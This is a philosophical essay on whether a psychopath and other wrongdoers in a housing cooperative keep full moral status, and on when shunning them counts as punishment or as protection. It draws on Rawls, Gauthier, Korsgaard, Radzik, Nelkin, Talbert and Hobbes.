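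The fifth line assumes that anything that is not a person has the same moral status as an animal. In *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, Korsgaard rejects a similar legal division between persons and property. She proposes a third category for animals, which she thinks can have some rights without being persons. If she is right, there may also be room for a fourth category for agents like Ben, who passes both Warren's test of personhood and DeGrazia and Millum's.

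Even someone who cared only about interests would have to treat Ben differently from a fox, because Ben needs protection against some harms that a fox can't suffer. He can dread a ten-year sentence, feel humiliated when someone reads his letters aloud, and lose a holiday he has been planning.

### The reciprocity condition in Rawls and Gauthier

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that we owe justice to those who can give justice in return, meaning those with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. He called this capacity sufficient for a claim to equal justice but left open whether it is necessary. He assumed that nearly everyone has it, so he thought leaving the question open caused no serious practical problem. He suggested that we may not owe strict justice to creatures without the capacity, but he thought it wrong to be cruel to them.

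If the capacity is sufficient but not necessary, Ben may still have a claim to justice without it. Rawls bases that claim on what people are capable of rather than what they do, so Ada has a full claim to justice even while she is pouring bleach into window boxes.

Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends this method from justice to all of morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, he concludes that animals have no direct moral standing, because the people choosing the rules know that they are not animals. But they do not know whether they are psychopaths or the parents of one, so they would have reason to choose rules that protect psychopaths.

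Murphy used the same method in 1977 but reached a quite different conclusion from that of his earlier paper. He proposed that a being has a right to something if rational agents who didn't know their own position would choose a law guaranteeing it. Such agents would want a minimum level of security for everyone. They would extend it to children and to people with severe cognitive disabilities, because anyone might become disabled or have a disabled child. Murphy called these guarantees "Social Contract Rights", to distinguish them from the "Autonomy Rights" that protect a person's own choices. On this view, a small child with a throat infection has no right to refuse penicillin but does have a right to be given it.

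Murphy does not discuss psychopaths there, but his reasoning seems to cover Ben. Anyone might have a child like him, and damage to the frontal lobes can make a considerate adult callous. People choosing laws with this in mind would want Ben to have food, medical care and protection from torture, whether or not he could have taken part in the choice. They would also want the lock on the fridge, because they might turn out to be the diabetic member.

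Murphy also did not base such rights purely on self-interest. He thought any creature's interests have some claim on us, and wrote that we owe animals and "the insane" decent treatment partly for their own sake, and not as optional charity. He later reprinted both papers in *Retribution, Justice, and Therapy*, so he presumably thought they were compatible. If they are, a being with "the standing of an animal" is owed more than the phrase suggests.

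In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treats morality as constraints that self-interested agents would accept because everyone who accepts them does better. On this view, morality covers only those who are disposed to cooperate and have something to offer. Gauthier accepted that this excludes animals and people with severe congenital disabilities.

Korsgaard objects to bargains of this general kind that they give nobody a reason to comply when cheating pays. Gauthier's answer is that a settled disposition to cooperate with other cooperators can pay better than a disposition to cheat, if people are good enough at telling which is which. Suppose cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let *r* be the proportion of cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other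 and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator. Then:

- a cooperator can expect 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- a cheat can expect 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

Cooperators do better than cheats when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, where *p* is the chance that cooperators recognise one another, *q* is the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator, and *r* is the share of people who are cooperators. So *p* must be a little more than twice *q* if 90% of people are cooperators, and more than three times *q* if only half are.

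This is a respectable answer to Korsgaard's objection, and it gives the members a good reason not to rely on Ben's promises. But the numbers measure only what each party gains by dealing with the other, so they do not show that Ben's broken leg would matter less than someone else's.

Gauthier's line also does not separate people with a conscience from people without one. It includes someone who cares about nobody but has trained himself to keep agreements for his own benefit, and it excludes a kind man who is too ill to contribute anything. David Hume's eighteenth-century version, which Korsgaard quotes, has an even odder result. Hume thought that we would owe gentle treatment but not justice to rational creatures too weak to resist us or to make us feel their resentment, which implies that a psychopath with a private army has a better claim to justice than a gentle invalid.

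The table gives the result for each agent, reading Rawls's capacity as necessary for strict justice, which he did not commit himself to.

| Agent | Kantian moral agency | Rawls's sense of justice | Gauthier's disposition to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, if he is incapable of responding to moral reasons | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless self-interest makes him reliable |
| Ben, if he is capable but never bothers | Inside | Inside | Outside |
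| Ada | Inside | Inside | Inside for most members, doubtful for her neighbour |
| Cy | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| A newborn | Outside, unless potential counts | Inside, because Rawls counts potential | Outside for now |

Only Gauthier's version excludes an agent for rejecting others' claims. The other two exclude only the incapable, who have the better excuse.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

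Philosophers often defend animals by pointing out that some human beings also lack reason, speech or autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the argument from marginal cases. It works at least as well for Ben:

1. If being unable to treat others morally lowers Ben's status, it lowers the status of everyone with the same inability.
2. Newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same inability.
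3. Their status is not lower.
4. So being unable to treat others morally does not lower Ben's status.

A few philosophers would deny the third line. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley accepts that newborn babies have no serious right to life and that some adult animals may have one. But his test is whether a being has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences, and Ben easily passes. So even Tooley's view gives the members no reason to think Ben has a lower moral status.

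Most people who favour the reciprocity condition still want to include infants. They might say that an infant's potential to become a moral agent is enough. It is not obvious why it should be, since a girl who will be able to vote next year cannot vote this year. Potential also gives no reason to include people whose lifelong disabilities prevent them from becoming moral agents. If potential does count, the members have to ask whether Ben has any. The evidence that psychopaths can sometimes empathise when asked to suggests that many psychopaths do.

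Kinship might also be a basis for moral status. Perhaps human beings naturally develop a moral sense, so that one who never does still belongs to a kind that does. Or perhaps we owe special concern to people with severe disabilities because they are our daughters and brothers. Critics reply that neither consideration shows why we may treat an animal with equal capacities less well. But if kinship protects a man who will never speak, it also protects Ben, who belongs to the same species as the other members and has a mother.

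Anyone who grants moral status to infants but denies it to Ben has to find a relevant difference between them. The most obvious difference is that Ben is dangerous, but so is a disabled man who lashes out when he is frightened, and nobody concludes that his pain matters less, even if his carers have to hold his arms. Guilt would be a relevant difference, but an agent who cannot respond to moral reasons isn't guilty of anything. Guilt might matter in Ada's case, and some philosophers argue that wrongdoers forfeit some of their rights. But that claim is about what she has done, and she could forfeit a right only if she had the status to hold it.

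The reciprocity condition contains a more modest idea worth keeping. If Ben never lends anything, the others may reasonably stop lending him things. People share tools, favours and trust partly on the understanding that others will do the same, so someone who won't has little ground for complaint when they stop. This applies more clearly to someone who refuses to reciprocate than to someone who can't. But Ben's claim not to have his fingers broken never depended on his lending tools.

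### What the standing of an animal would still forbid

Suppose Murphy was right and Ben has only the standing of an animal. Kant thought our duties concerning animals are really duties to humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards human beings. Carruthers similarly says that someone who tortures a cat for fun may show the same indifference to suffering in how he treats rational agents. On this view, the members should not torment Ben, because doing so would make them worse neighbours to one another.

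It is strange to judge the tormenting of Ben only by its effect on other people, because this leaves out Ben, the person most affected. If tormenting him for an hour every Friday made everyone else more patient at supper, the argument would count in favour of it.

In *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014), Jeff Sebo argues that Kant's "humanity formula", as usually interpreted, gives even human beings only indirect moral status. The formula tells us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, and by "humanity" Kant meant roughly the capacity for rational choice. But human beings are also animals that can get cold and break bones. Sebo concludes that Kantians can protect human beings from such harms only by extending direct concern to all sentient animals.

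Korsgaard reaches a similar result by adding to Kant's account of choice. When the member who is baking expects others to leave the oven alone, she claims the authority to make a rule. She also claims that what is good for her should matter to others simply because it is good for her. A dog cannot make rules, but things can be good or bad for it. So if having a good of one's own is enough to support her claim on others, it is enough to support the dog's claim on her. We can be committed to animals even though, in Korsgaard's words, they "cannot be reciprocally committed to us".

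When people ask for help, they don't seem to be appealing to their ability to make and follow rules. If the baker burns her hand and shouts for cold water, she is appealing to the pain, and she would expect the same help if a blow to the head had left her unable to follow a rule. I don't think this is a proof, since a determined Kantian could reply that her good matters because she can make and follow rules, and that she is wrong to expect the same help without that ability.

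Korsgaard holds that we may not sacrifice one creature's good just to benefit another, and that painful or fatal experiments on animals are therefore wrong. On her account, if Ben had the moral standing of an animal, it would be wrong to experiment on him to find a cure for psychopathy, and wrong for the members to drive him out of his flat by shunning him for their own convenience.

Ben would lose control over his life. Korsgaard accepts that animals living among people need some human control, for their safety and ours, and she sees no point in giving them political liberty because they do not live by values of their own choosing. On that basis, a guardian could decide where Ben lives and whom he sees, even if nobody else was at risk. This would be a serious loss to someone who can make such decisions himself, and it is the main practical reason to resist the comparison with animals.

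### Other grounds for moral status

Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, holds that a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that its interests therefore count. On this view Ben's toothache matters as much as an equally painful toothache in a saint. If his feelings are shallow, bereavement may be less bad for him than for others, but only because he suffers less. Ada's malice earns no discount on her pain either. (Whether a being that feels nothing could have moral status is a question about some aliens and AI systems, and does not affect anyone in the building.)

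Sentience does not guarantee Ben's protection, however. Korsgaard quotes Singer as saying it would be right to experiment on a brain-damaged human if that were the only way to save several lives. A utilitarian could likewise sacrifice Ben if the total benefit were large enough. But a utilitarian could sacrifice the treasurer for the same reason, so this is not evidence that Ben's status is lower than hers.

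Grant Gillett and Jiaochen Huang argued in *What We Owe the Psychopath* that society has obligations to psychopaths because abuse, a harm with social causes, contributed to their condition. A reply, *Ethical Obligations to Psychopaths are Not Dependent on Development or Abuse* (2013), points out that some psychopaths had no abusive childhood and asks whether they are less worthy of understanding and treatment. It argues that being human is enough to give psychopaths a claim on their communities, and stresses that their brains are defective, whatever the cause.

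As the reply says, Ben's basic status cannot depend on how his parents treated him. But past abuse could still create an additional obligation to him. If Ben grew up in a county children's home where the staff beat him, the county owes him something that it does not owe to a psychopath from a happy family. It would also owe something to any other child beaten there. The appeal to a defective brain adds little, because if being human is enough, Ben would have the same claim with an ordinary brain, and so would Ada. Larsen also disputes the evidence for the defect.

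It is harder to explain why being human should be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few recent writers are willing to treat it as morally relevant in itself. The members can leave that question open in Ben's case, because he also has feelings, plans and a point of view. Being human matters most as an argument for people who have very little else in common with others.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant said that we cannot deny all respect even to a vicious man, although his deeds make him unworthy of it. He therefore condemned punishments that disgrace humanity itself, such as having dogs tear a man apart or cutting off his nose and ears. He accepted severe punishments, including death for murderers. But he argued that treating someone as worthless wrongly assumes that he could never improve, since a human being can never entirely lose the predisposition to good.

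This protects Ada completely, and it protects a Ben who could consider other people but never bothers. It is less clear that it protects a Ben who is incapable of considering them, because he would lack the predisposition that Kant relies on. Kant avoided the problem by denying that any such human being exists. A philosopher writing on the website AskPhilosophers leaves a similar gap. On this philosopher's view, a capacity for moral judgment and conduct should suffice for human rights, even without love or remorse, and this includes people who could yet come to restrain themselves for moral reasons. The same writer warns that anger makes us prone to error, and says that if someone's humanity can emerge, humane treatment is most likely to bring it out. Since nobody can be sure that Ben will never change, this is a strong practical reason to treat him as though he might.

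The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita does not base respect on any capacity. He holds that we owe unconditional respect even to the most terrible evildoers, and that nobody may kill them in the spirit of ridding the world of vermin. His best-known example concerns people who had done no wrong. As a young man, he worked in a psychiatric hospital where some patients had been ill for decades and had lost almost everything that gives a life meaning. He admired the few psychiatrists who spoke sincerely of the patients' dignity. Then a nun visited, and she spoke and moved among the patients as though they were fully her equals. Gaita could not doubt that she was right to do so, and her behavior showed him that even the psychiatrists he admired had been condescending.

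Gaita holds that neither incapacity nor wickedness reduces what we owe someone. The obvious objection is that someone who watched the nun and felt nothing would have gained no reason to agree with her. People can also love their dogs tenderly, and few conclude that the dogs are their equals. Gaita would probably reply that we can see some moral truths only through examples like the nun's. That is possible, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts this one.

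His view accounts for a kind of wrong that the arguments about interests can miss. Suppose the members have good grounds for making Ben leave, and they find him another flat, so he loses very little. If they spray the doorway with disinfectant and joke about pest control as he goes, they wrong him even if he doesn't care.

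## Shunning as blame or punishment

Ada keeps her full moral status however badly she behaves, but nobody has to eat supper with her. Most of the members who avoid her say she deserves it. They don't claim to be protecting themselves, since she has never harmed them. They are using avoidance to blame or punish her, and that needs its own defence.

### Mill and Kant on avoiding bad people

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that we have a right to avoid people, though not to parade the avoidance, because we are exercising our own freedom and not attacking theirs. He applied this to faults that mainly hurt the person who has them, such as rashness, conceit or living beyond one's means. Mill thought that someone with these faults might arouse pity or dislike but not resentment, and that the worst others may do is leave him to himself. So a member who finds Cy tedious can sit at another table. But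 if she sighs and picks up her plate whenever he sits down, she is also penalising him for his jars.

This restriction doesn't protect Ada, because Mill allowed society to punish people who injure others. The members may therefore let her see that they are avoiding her. Mill also condemned selfishly failing to defend others against injury, and a member who hears the recordings every night and says nothing might be guilty of that. But he also listed resentment out of proportion to the provocation as a vice. Ada may be guilty of it, and the members could easily become guilty too.

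Mill trusted public opinion more about injuries to others than about private habits, because people judging an injury only have to consider how such conduct would affect them. This is a reason to trust the members when they say the recordings are intolerable, but much less of a reason to trust them about who started the quarrel.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant held that we have a duty to be sociable and not isolate ourselves. He was reluctant to make an exception for the company of the wicked, because we could avoid them completely only by withdrawing from the world, and because we are not competent to judge their characters. But he made an exception for scandal, meaning vice that openly shows contempt for the strict laws of duty. In that case, he held, we must end the association or keep it to a minimum, even if the law imposes no penalty. Otherwise anyone rich enough to bribe hangers-on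 with luxuries could buy the honour that belongs to virtue.

In *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*, Gregory connects this exception to a duty to make virtue attractive by joining it to social graces such as courtesy and hospitality. People fulfil this duty mainly by being gracious and appreciating graciousness in others, and they should ostracize others only in extreme and public cases. Gregory adds that we should correct "false shame", which arises when people treat something unusual as if it were forbidden. On this reading, a good Kantian would refuse to shun Cy and would also tell the others that there is nothing wrong with collecting rainwater.

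Mill and Kant might disagree about Ada if she were discreet. For Mill it is enough that she torments her neighbour. Kant's exception applies if she boasts about the bleach at supper, but perhaps not if she denies everything. His caution about judging character is sensible, but his exception does more to protect the honour of virtue than to protect her neighbour. It would let guests keep visiting a host who beat his servants in private but was charming in public.

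### What turns avoidance into punishment

Linda Radzik gave a fuller account of informal punishment in three lectures in 2018. *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (Radzik, Bennett and colleagues, 2020) contains the lectures and replies from three critics. Radzik defines punishment as authorized, intentional, reprobative, reactive harming, a definition she borrows from the philosophy of criminal law. She argues that ordinary people's rebukes and pointed silences can meet all five conditions.

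The opening chapter of Radzik and colleagues uses prison as its main example, but its conditions for punishment are easy to apply to Ada. To count as punishment, the members' silence must harm her, so it does not punish her if she prefers to eat alone. It must also be a reaction to something they think she did wrong, and it must express disapproval, which also distinguishes a fine from a fee.

The members must also intend the harm as a response to what she did. Radzik imagines a sheriff who seals a cave without knowing that a criminal is inside. The sheriff isn't punishing the criminal, and still wouldn't be if he trapped him on purpose to stop him from testifying about bribes. Finally, the members need the authority to impose the penalty. A mob that attacks a convicted criminal is assaulting him rather than punishing him, even if he had a fair trial. On Messina's reading of Radzik, being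 someone's social equal can be enough authority to impose informal penalties.

Radzik finds everyday cases in a newspaper advice column. One woman lied to her brother about seeing his girlfriend with another man, and after he caught her in the lie, he avoided being alone with her. Radzik takes the columnist to imply that she deserved it. In another letter, a man had cheerfully asked a colleague, Polly, about her holiday, not knowing that she had suffered a miscarriage. A year later she was still cold towards him. The columnist thought Polly was in the wrong if she kept her distance to punish him, since he had no duty to know. But if she kept away because he reminded her of a terrible week, she would not be punishing him.

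The condition about intention also matters for warnings. Messina illustrates Radzik's account with someone who sees a friend's wife, Ana, flirting behind the friend's back and tells him, knowing this will end the relationship. But if the witness tells him because he ought to know, Ana's loss is a side effect and this isn't punishment by the sheriff's test. Likewise, a member who tells a new tenant about Ada may be punishing Ada or just informing the tenant.

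People can also refuse to deal with someone for several reasons at once. Radzik's second lecture discusses a consumer boycott of an unjust business, and boycotts show the variety well. Suppose that Ada sells marmalade and four members stop buying it:

- Tom doesn't want his money to pay for her loudspeakers. He is avoiding complicity, and would stop buying even if nobody ever found out.
- Priya wants to declare publicly that the recordings are wrong. Her protest can succeed even if Ada's sales don't fall.
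- Leo wants to make the recordings too expensive to continue. He is coercing Ada, and will buy marmalade again the morning after they stop.
- Ruth wants Ada to lose money because of what she has already done. She is punishing Ada, and may hold out for some time after the recordings stop.

Only Ruth's reason requires Ada to be culpable. If Ada turned out to be unable to understand why the noise mattered, Tom and Leo could carry on as before. Leo would still have to justify coercing her, but he could do so by citing the neighbour's need to sleep.

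### Making amends, and the limits on punishment

As Messina explains, Radzik sets two conditions on justified social punishment. The target must have done something wrong, so nobody may punish an innocent person even if doing so would be useful. The punishment must also do some good, so nobody may hurt a wrongdoer merely because she has done wrong. Radzik is unusually strict about what counts as enough good, requiring that those who punish be pressing the wrongdoer to make amends. Deterring others or helping the victim isn't enough.

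This makes it fairly clear what the members should do. Ada could stop the recordings, replace the plants, apologise to her neighbour and tell his visitors that she lied. The members should tell her that they want this, and should start talking to her again when she has done it. If they never explain their silence, she may think they simply dislike her. Radzik thinks gossip has a similar defect, because it does not confront the wrongdoer with what she did.

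Even when silence is directed at the right person, it easily becomes excessive, because each member decides only their own share and nobody decides the total. Suppose that twenty-eight members each think a week of silence toward Ada is fair. If they take turns, someone will be refusing to speak to her for more than six months. If they all begin on Monday, nobody in the building will speak to her for a week.

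Social punishment also lacks the safeguards of a trial. Nobody has to hear Ada's side, some people may join in only because they want her flat, and her friends may suffer for standing by her. In a passage that Radzik and colleagues quote, Mill warned that social tyranny "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression.

The effects are also hard to predict. Radzik describes a trend in the United States of posting videos of people overdosing, sometimes in front of their children. Some of those filmed were so ashamed that they sought treatment, but for others the permanent record of one of the worst moments of their lives made recovery harder.

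Punishers need standing as well. In Radzik's example, Susan, who is habitually late, scolds a friend for keeping her waiting. By Radzik's definition, Susan isn't punishing her friend, because she lacks the authority. Messina thinks it is more natural to say that she is punishing him but has no right to, just as a tyrant who jails a dissident punishes him. Messina's description is better. Under Radzik's definition, a member who plays loud music every night could deny punishing Ada unfairly on the grounds that, as a hypocrite, he cannot punish her at all.

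The book's three critics, Christopher Bennett, George Sher and Glen Pettigrove, challenge Radzik's definition, her justification and its application to real cases, and they offer other views of what responses to wrongdoing can mean. Messina's own main objection is to the requirement that punishment aim at amends. Suppose someone does a severe wrong and is too stubborn to atone, whatever others do. Nobody could sensibly aim to improve him, so on Radzik's view nobody may punish him. Messina thinks the seriousness of the wrong, deterrence and the need to restore the victim's status could still justify punishment.

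Messina's objection holds for wrongdoers who could atone but won't. If Ada's refusal to apologise made it wrong to punish her, she would gain a protection that a more decent person in her place would lack. The objection is less convincing when someone cannot see that he did anything wrong. Such a person may not be culpable, and Radzik uses "wrongdoer" only for people who are.

### The argument from moral incapacity

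Ben may be someone of this kind. If he is, there is a simple argument against punishing him with silence:

1. Blame and punishment fit only agents who can respond to moral reasons.
2. A morally incapable agent cannot respond to moral reasons.
3. So blame and punishment do not fit a morally incapable agent.
4. Punitive shunning is a form of blame or punishment.
5. So punitive shunning does not fit a morally incapable agent.

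The second line is true by definition and the fourth is hard to deny, so nearly all the controversy is about the first. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, describes a broadly retributive view that blame and punishment are fitting responses to wrongdoing for which the agent is culpable or responsible. To get from this view to the first line, we need a reason to think that incapable agents are never culpable. Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, finds one in the philosopher Jay Wallace's claim that it would be unfair to hold people to moral demands they cannot understand. On this view, blaming a psychopath would be like resenting a parrot for swearing.

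Ramirez also distinguishes an excuse, which concerns a single act, from an exemption, which concerns the agent. If Ben left the bath running because he fell asleep after working two nights in a row, he has an excuse. The members may have been wrong about his attitude to their ceiling, but they can still blame him for other things. If Ben can't respond to any moral reason, he is exempt even for what he does carefully and on purpose. Sinnott-Armstrong would apply much the same idea in the criminal courts, which would find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and then have them confined and treated.

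The argument does not oblige anyone to spend time with Ben. Strawson thought we could take the objective attitude towards people like Ben, treating them as people to manage or "perhaps simply to be avoided". We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't really quarrel or reason with him. The attitude can include fear or pity but, as the Open University's commentary on Strawson's essay notes, not the full range of reactive feelings.

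Members who punish Ben by avoiding him want him to be sorry. Members who avoid him because they see him objectively would have no reason to wait for an apology if he stopped being a danger. (Whether they may avoid him to prevent harm is a separate question.)

Strawson was pessimistic about taking the objective attitude towards everyone, but the philosopher Tamler Sommers argues that the results would be far more acceptable than they appear. Even a pessimist could accept taking this attitude towards one man, though it may harm him a good deal. Someone whom others blame can argue back, apologise and hope that the matter will end there. If the members decide that Ben is simply a problem to manage, they may stop listening to his explanations, even true ones.

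### Whether an incapable agent can deserve blame

Philosophers who argue about the first line usually imagine an idealised psychopath who reasons well and acts deliberately but cannot see anyone else's pain as a reason to stop. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, sets out three views of him.

| View | Is he cruel? | Is it appropriate to resent him? |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Watson | Yes | No |
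| T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert | Yes | Yes |
| Dana Nelkin | No | No |

Nelkin relies on the difference between disrespecting people and merely failing to respect them. She borrows an example from Watson, who imagined a simple creature called Psychlops that cares only about getting tasty food. If Psychlops ate someone, the victim's death would not matter to it, but it is too simple to be malicious. Watson thought that human psychopaths were different. They live among us as colleagues and relatives, they can deliberately set themselves against what other people want, and they can endorse the pain they cause. Nelkin replies that if they can't see other people's interests as reasons, it isn't clear that they show any more ill will than Psychlops. (*Psychopaths and blame* also denies that full blame is justified, because of what psychopaths are able to intend.)

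Nelkin also compares cruelty with kindness. A man with no moral understanding might give other people a good time because he enjoys seeing them have one. Nelkin thinks we would not call him kind, since he does it for his own pleasure and not for their sake. By the same reasoning, a man with no moral understanding who enjoys making people suffer isn't cruel. Kimberly Ferzan, who reviewed the paper for the online journal Jotwell, found this Nelkin's most compelling argument.

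Talbert suspects that the man seems unkind partly because Nelkin gives him a taste for beer, cigarettes and car chases. If he loved sharing opera and good wine, and enjoyed giving people things that made their lives go well, we might feel something close to gratitude. We don't withdraw our thanks when a stranger who has helped us says that it was a pleasure.

Another weakness of the comparison is that cruelty may have nothing that corresponds to acting for someone's sake. Nelkin admits that she isn't sure what would. Cruelty may require only wanting another person to suffer, without the care for her that kindness may require.

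That would make a sadist cruel, but not Ben, because he never wants anyone to suffer. Another of Talbert's arguments fits Ben better. Suppose two people knowingly injure you to get something they want, and neither gives much thought to whether it is justified. The first could have seen that it was wrong, but the second is a psychopath and could not. Talbert sees no good reason to resent only the first, since both knew what they were doing to you and did it for the same reason.

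He also finds a problem in Nelkin's explanation of why indifference is blameworthy. She describes an indifferent person as someone who is aware of a moral fact and still does not care. But the first attacker in Talbert's example could have been aware of the moral fact and wasn't. If a lack of awareness excuses the psychopath, it should also excuse many ordinary thoughtless people, including a Ben who could have considered the insulin's owner but didn't.

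A defender of the first line can reply that an unused ability affects fairness, even if it doesn't affect what the attacker was thinking. The diabetic member can fairly hold the capable Ben to the demand that he consider her, because he could have met it, whereas the incapable Ben could not have.

This reply does not show that she would be wrong to resent the incapable Ben. Talbert suggests that resentment may require only the thought that someone has treated us, intentionally and without justification, in a way we didn't deserve. That thought could be true of either Ben, but its truth is not enough to justify punishment. Her private resentment need not hurt Ben, whereas members who organise a punitive silence intend to hurt him. It is much harder to defend hurting someone for failing to do what he could not do.

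The appeal to fairness has an uncomfortable result in the case, described by Watson's critics, of a slave owner who cannot appreciate the moral demands of the people he enslaves. The critics insist that those people may hold him accountable. According to Jotwell's review, Nelkin agrees that he has a bad character but denies that he is accountable, provided that he truly cannot grasp the demands. Most actual slaveholders probably did not meet that condition, since they recognised moral demands from their own families and had a strong motive for ignoring the rest.

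As a compromise, Ramirez accepts that it would be unfair to resent psychopaths, but thinks they remain open to non-moral blame. A psychopath who attacks a man for his wallet has judged that nothing about the victim counts against the attack. Ramirez thinks hatred, disgust and contempt can be appropriate responses to this judgment, even if the psychopath has no moral understanding. Ramirez compares the psychopath to an atheist in a religious community who works on the day of rest. It would be unfair to damn her for ignoring reasons she cannot appreciate, but he thinks it may be appropriate to express contempt for the values her choice reveals.

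The example counts against Ramirez, because most outsiders would think her neighbours should leave her alone and keep their contempt to themselves. Contempt is also harsher in one way than the resentment Ramirez rules out. The diabetic member could give up her resentment if Ben apologised, but an apology won't satisfy people who despise him for what he is. If Ben's incapacity makes resentment unfair, Ramirez needs to explain why it doesn't make contempt unfair too.

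He is more persuasive when he points out that some psychopaths avoid prison and even prosper, so they must be able to follow rules. He quotes David Shoemaker, who thinks that a psychopath who understands the law and its penalties is eligible for criminal responsibility, because such a person can see that crime isn't worth it. The cooperative could likewise set a charge for throwing out other people's medicine. Ben would understand that, whether or not he could understand a reproach. If the members treated the charge purely as a price, it would be a fee rather than a fine, so it would not meet Radzik's definition of punishment.

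Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, offer practical reasons for holding psychopaths accountable. They are answering the legal scholar Stephen Morse, who calls psychopaths "morally colour blind" and thinks moral engagement with them is impossible. Godman and Jefferson accept that the most severe cases may not deserve blame, but they cite programmes that taught parents to show approval and disapproval consistently, after which children with psychopathic traits behaved somewhat better. They also argue that a community restates its rules when it blames someone, even if he doesn't care. Finally, they think it better to err on the side of accountability, since people outside a courtroom rarely know whether someone is a psychopath or how severe his condition is.

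These are good reasons to tell Ben off, but poor reasons to shun him. Parents need regular contact with the child to approve and disapprove consistently, and silence would cut off that contact. The members could restate the rule about the fridge by writing it on the door. They could also condemn what Ben did without condemning him, an option Godman and Jefferson themselves suggest. The argument from uncertainty weakens as the penalty grows, because a wasted rebuke does very little harm, while a month of punitive silence may seriously hurt a man who could not have done better. Godman and Jefferson want to keep people like Ben inside the moral community, which is hard to do while refusing to speak to them.

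### What the members may withdraw and what they still owe

People can respond to a wrong without trying to make anyone suffer. Scanlon holds that when someone has damaged a relationship with us, we may withdraw our trust, our friendship and our help with their projects, but that we still owe them some things regardless.

The man next door may stop greeting Ada, refuse to look after her spare key and decline to help her move a wardrobe. He is only adjusting his side of a relationship she has already damaged, so he doesn't need to hope that this will improve her. But he still must not lie to her visitors or pour bleach on her plants.

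The other members have less reason to withdraw from Ada, since she has been a good neighbour to them. But they have learned how she treats someone she hates, so they may reasonably confide in her less. An old friend might stay close to her and tell her that she is behaving disgracefully, which would probably do more good than shunning her too.

Whatever Ada has done, the members owe it to her to call an ambulance if she collapses, to be honest when they describe her conduct to others, and to hear her side before they vote on a penalty. They also have to keep their agreements with her. While she has a lease, nobody may turn off her hot water to express disapproval.

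Ben may lose many of the same things. He has given nobody any reason to trust him, and friendship needs some regard on both sides. If he is incapable of that regard, a member who keeps her distance isn't penalising him, because they have no basis for a friendship. If he is capable of it, she may also be angry and expect an apology before she lends him anything. Either way, he is still owed the ambulance, the honesty and the hot water.

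Since the members don't know which Ben they have, they could first ask him to apologise and replace the insulin. An apology would not prove that he meant it, but they would lose nothing by treating him as someone who might. If he only looks puzzled, they can stop waiting for him to be sorry. They can refuse to lend him the drill and still warn him before the plumber turns off the water.

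## Shunning as protection

Protective avoidance depends on what someone is likely to do, so people can defend it without deciding whether he is culpable. A member may refuse to lend Ben the drill simply because she wants it back undamaged, even if she doesn't think he deserves to go without one. People can also use protective avoidance towards those who have done nothing wrong. For example, the cooperative would ask a member with a stomach bug to stay out of the shared kitchen without anyone taking it as an accusation.

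A protective reason can also stop applying while people are still angry. If the members lock the fridge and Ben can no longer reach the insulin, they have no protective reason to keep him out of the kitchen, whatever they think of him.

Blame may still matter in deciding who pays for the protection. If Ben could have considered the insulin's owner and didn't bother, it seems fair to charge him for the lock. If he was incapable of considering her, the members have more reason to share the cost, as they would if the danger came from an old boiler.

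### Hobbes on people who break agreements

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), answered a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replied that nobody can survive for long without allies, and that no group formed for defence would knowingly admit or keep a man who breaks his agreements and thinks he is right to. The Foole may still prosper if other people misjudge him, but he is foolish to stake his safety on mistakes he cannot count on.

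Hobbes's reply to the Foole was meant to show him what was in his own interest, but it also gives the group a reason to exclude him that doesn't depend on his guilt. The argument works only against people whose record others know. Gauthier's defence of cooperation had the same limit, since it depended on how well cooperators can recognise cheats.

Hobbes also thought that people have a duty to accommodate themselves to one another. He compared a man who won't do so to a stone that builders throw away because it is too irregular to fit into a wall and too hard to cut. He thought people may likewise cast a man out of society if he insists on keeping things that he doesn't need and others do, and is too stubborn to correct.

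Ben threw out someone's insulin to make room for beer, so he puts his luxuries before other people's necessities. But the members can't call him incorrigible until they have tried to correct him. Cy would meet Hobbes's description only if someone urgently needed the cellar and he refused to move his jars. Comparing a person to a stone is also misleading in one respect, because builders owe a stone nothing and don't harm it by throwing it away.

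### A game with expulsion

Economists study such threats with public-goods games, in which players can keep their money or put it into a shared pot. Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens a round. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them, including anyone who contributed nothing. If one player keeps his tokens, the others expel him permanently, and he then receives only his 20 tokens a round.

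| Round | The player who may defect | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | 32 |
| He keeps his tokens | 44 | 24 |
| After the others expel him | 20 | 32 |

Defecting gains him 12 tokens immediately, but expulsion costs him 12 in every later round. If *n* rounds remain, counting the current one:

- contributing every time earns him 32*n*
- defecting at once earns him 44 + 20(*n* − 1), or 20*n* + 24

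Contributing therefore earns him more whenever more than two rounds remain. With ten rounds left, he earns 320 tokens by contributing and 224 by defecting at once.

If Ben is indifferent to the other players but follows incentives, the threat of expulsion is enough to make him cooperate. The others don't need to give him a conscience, and they may never have to expel him. This assumes that he thinks ahead, which not every callous person does. The man who bludgeoned a shopkeeper rather than go home for his wallet probably would not have considered what he could lose in later rounds.

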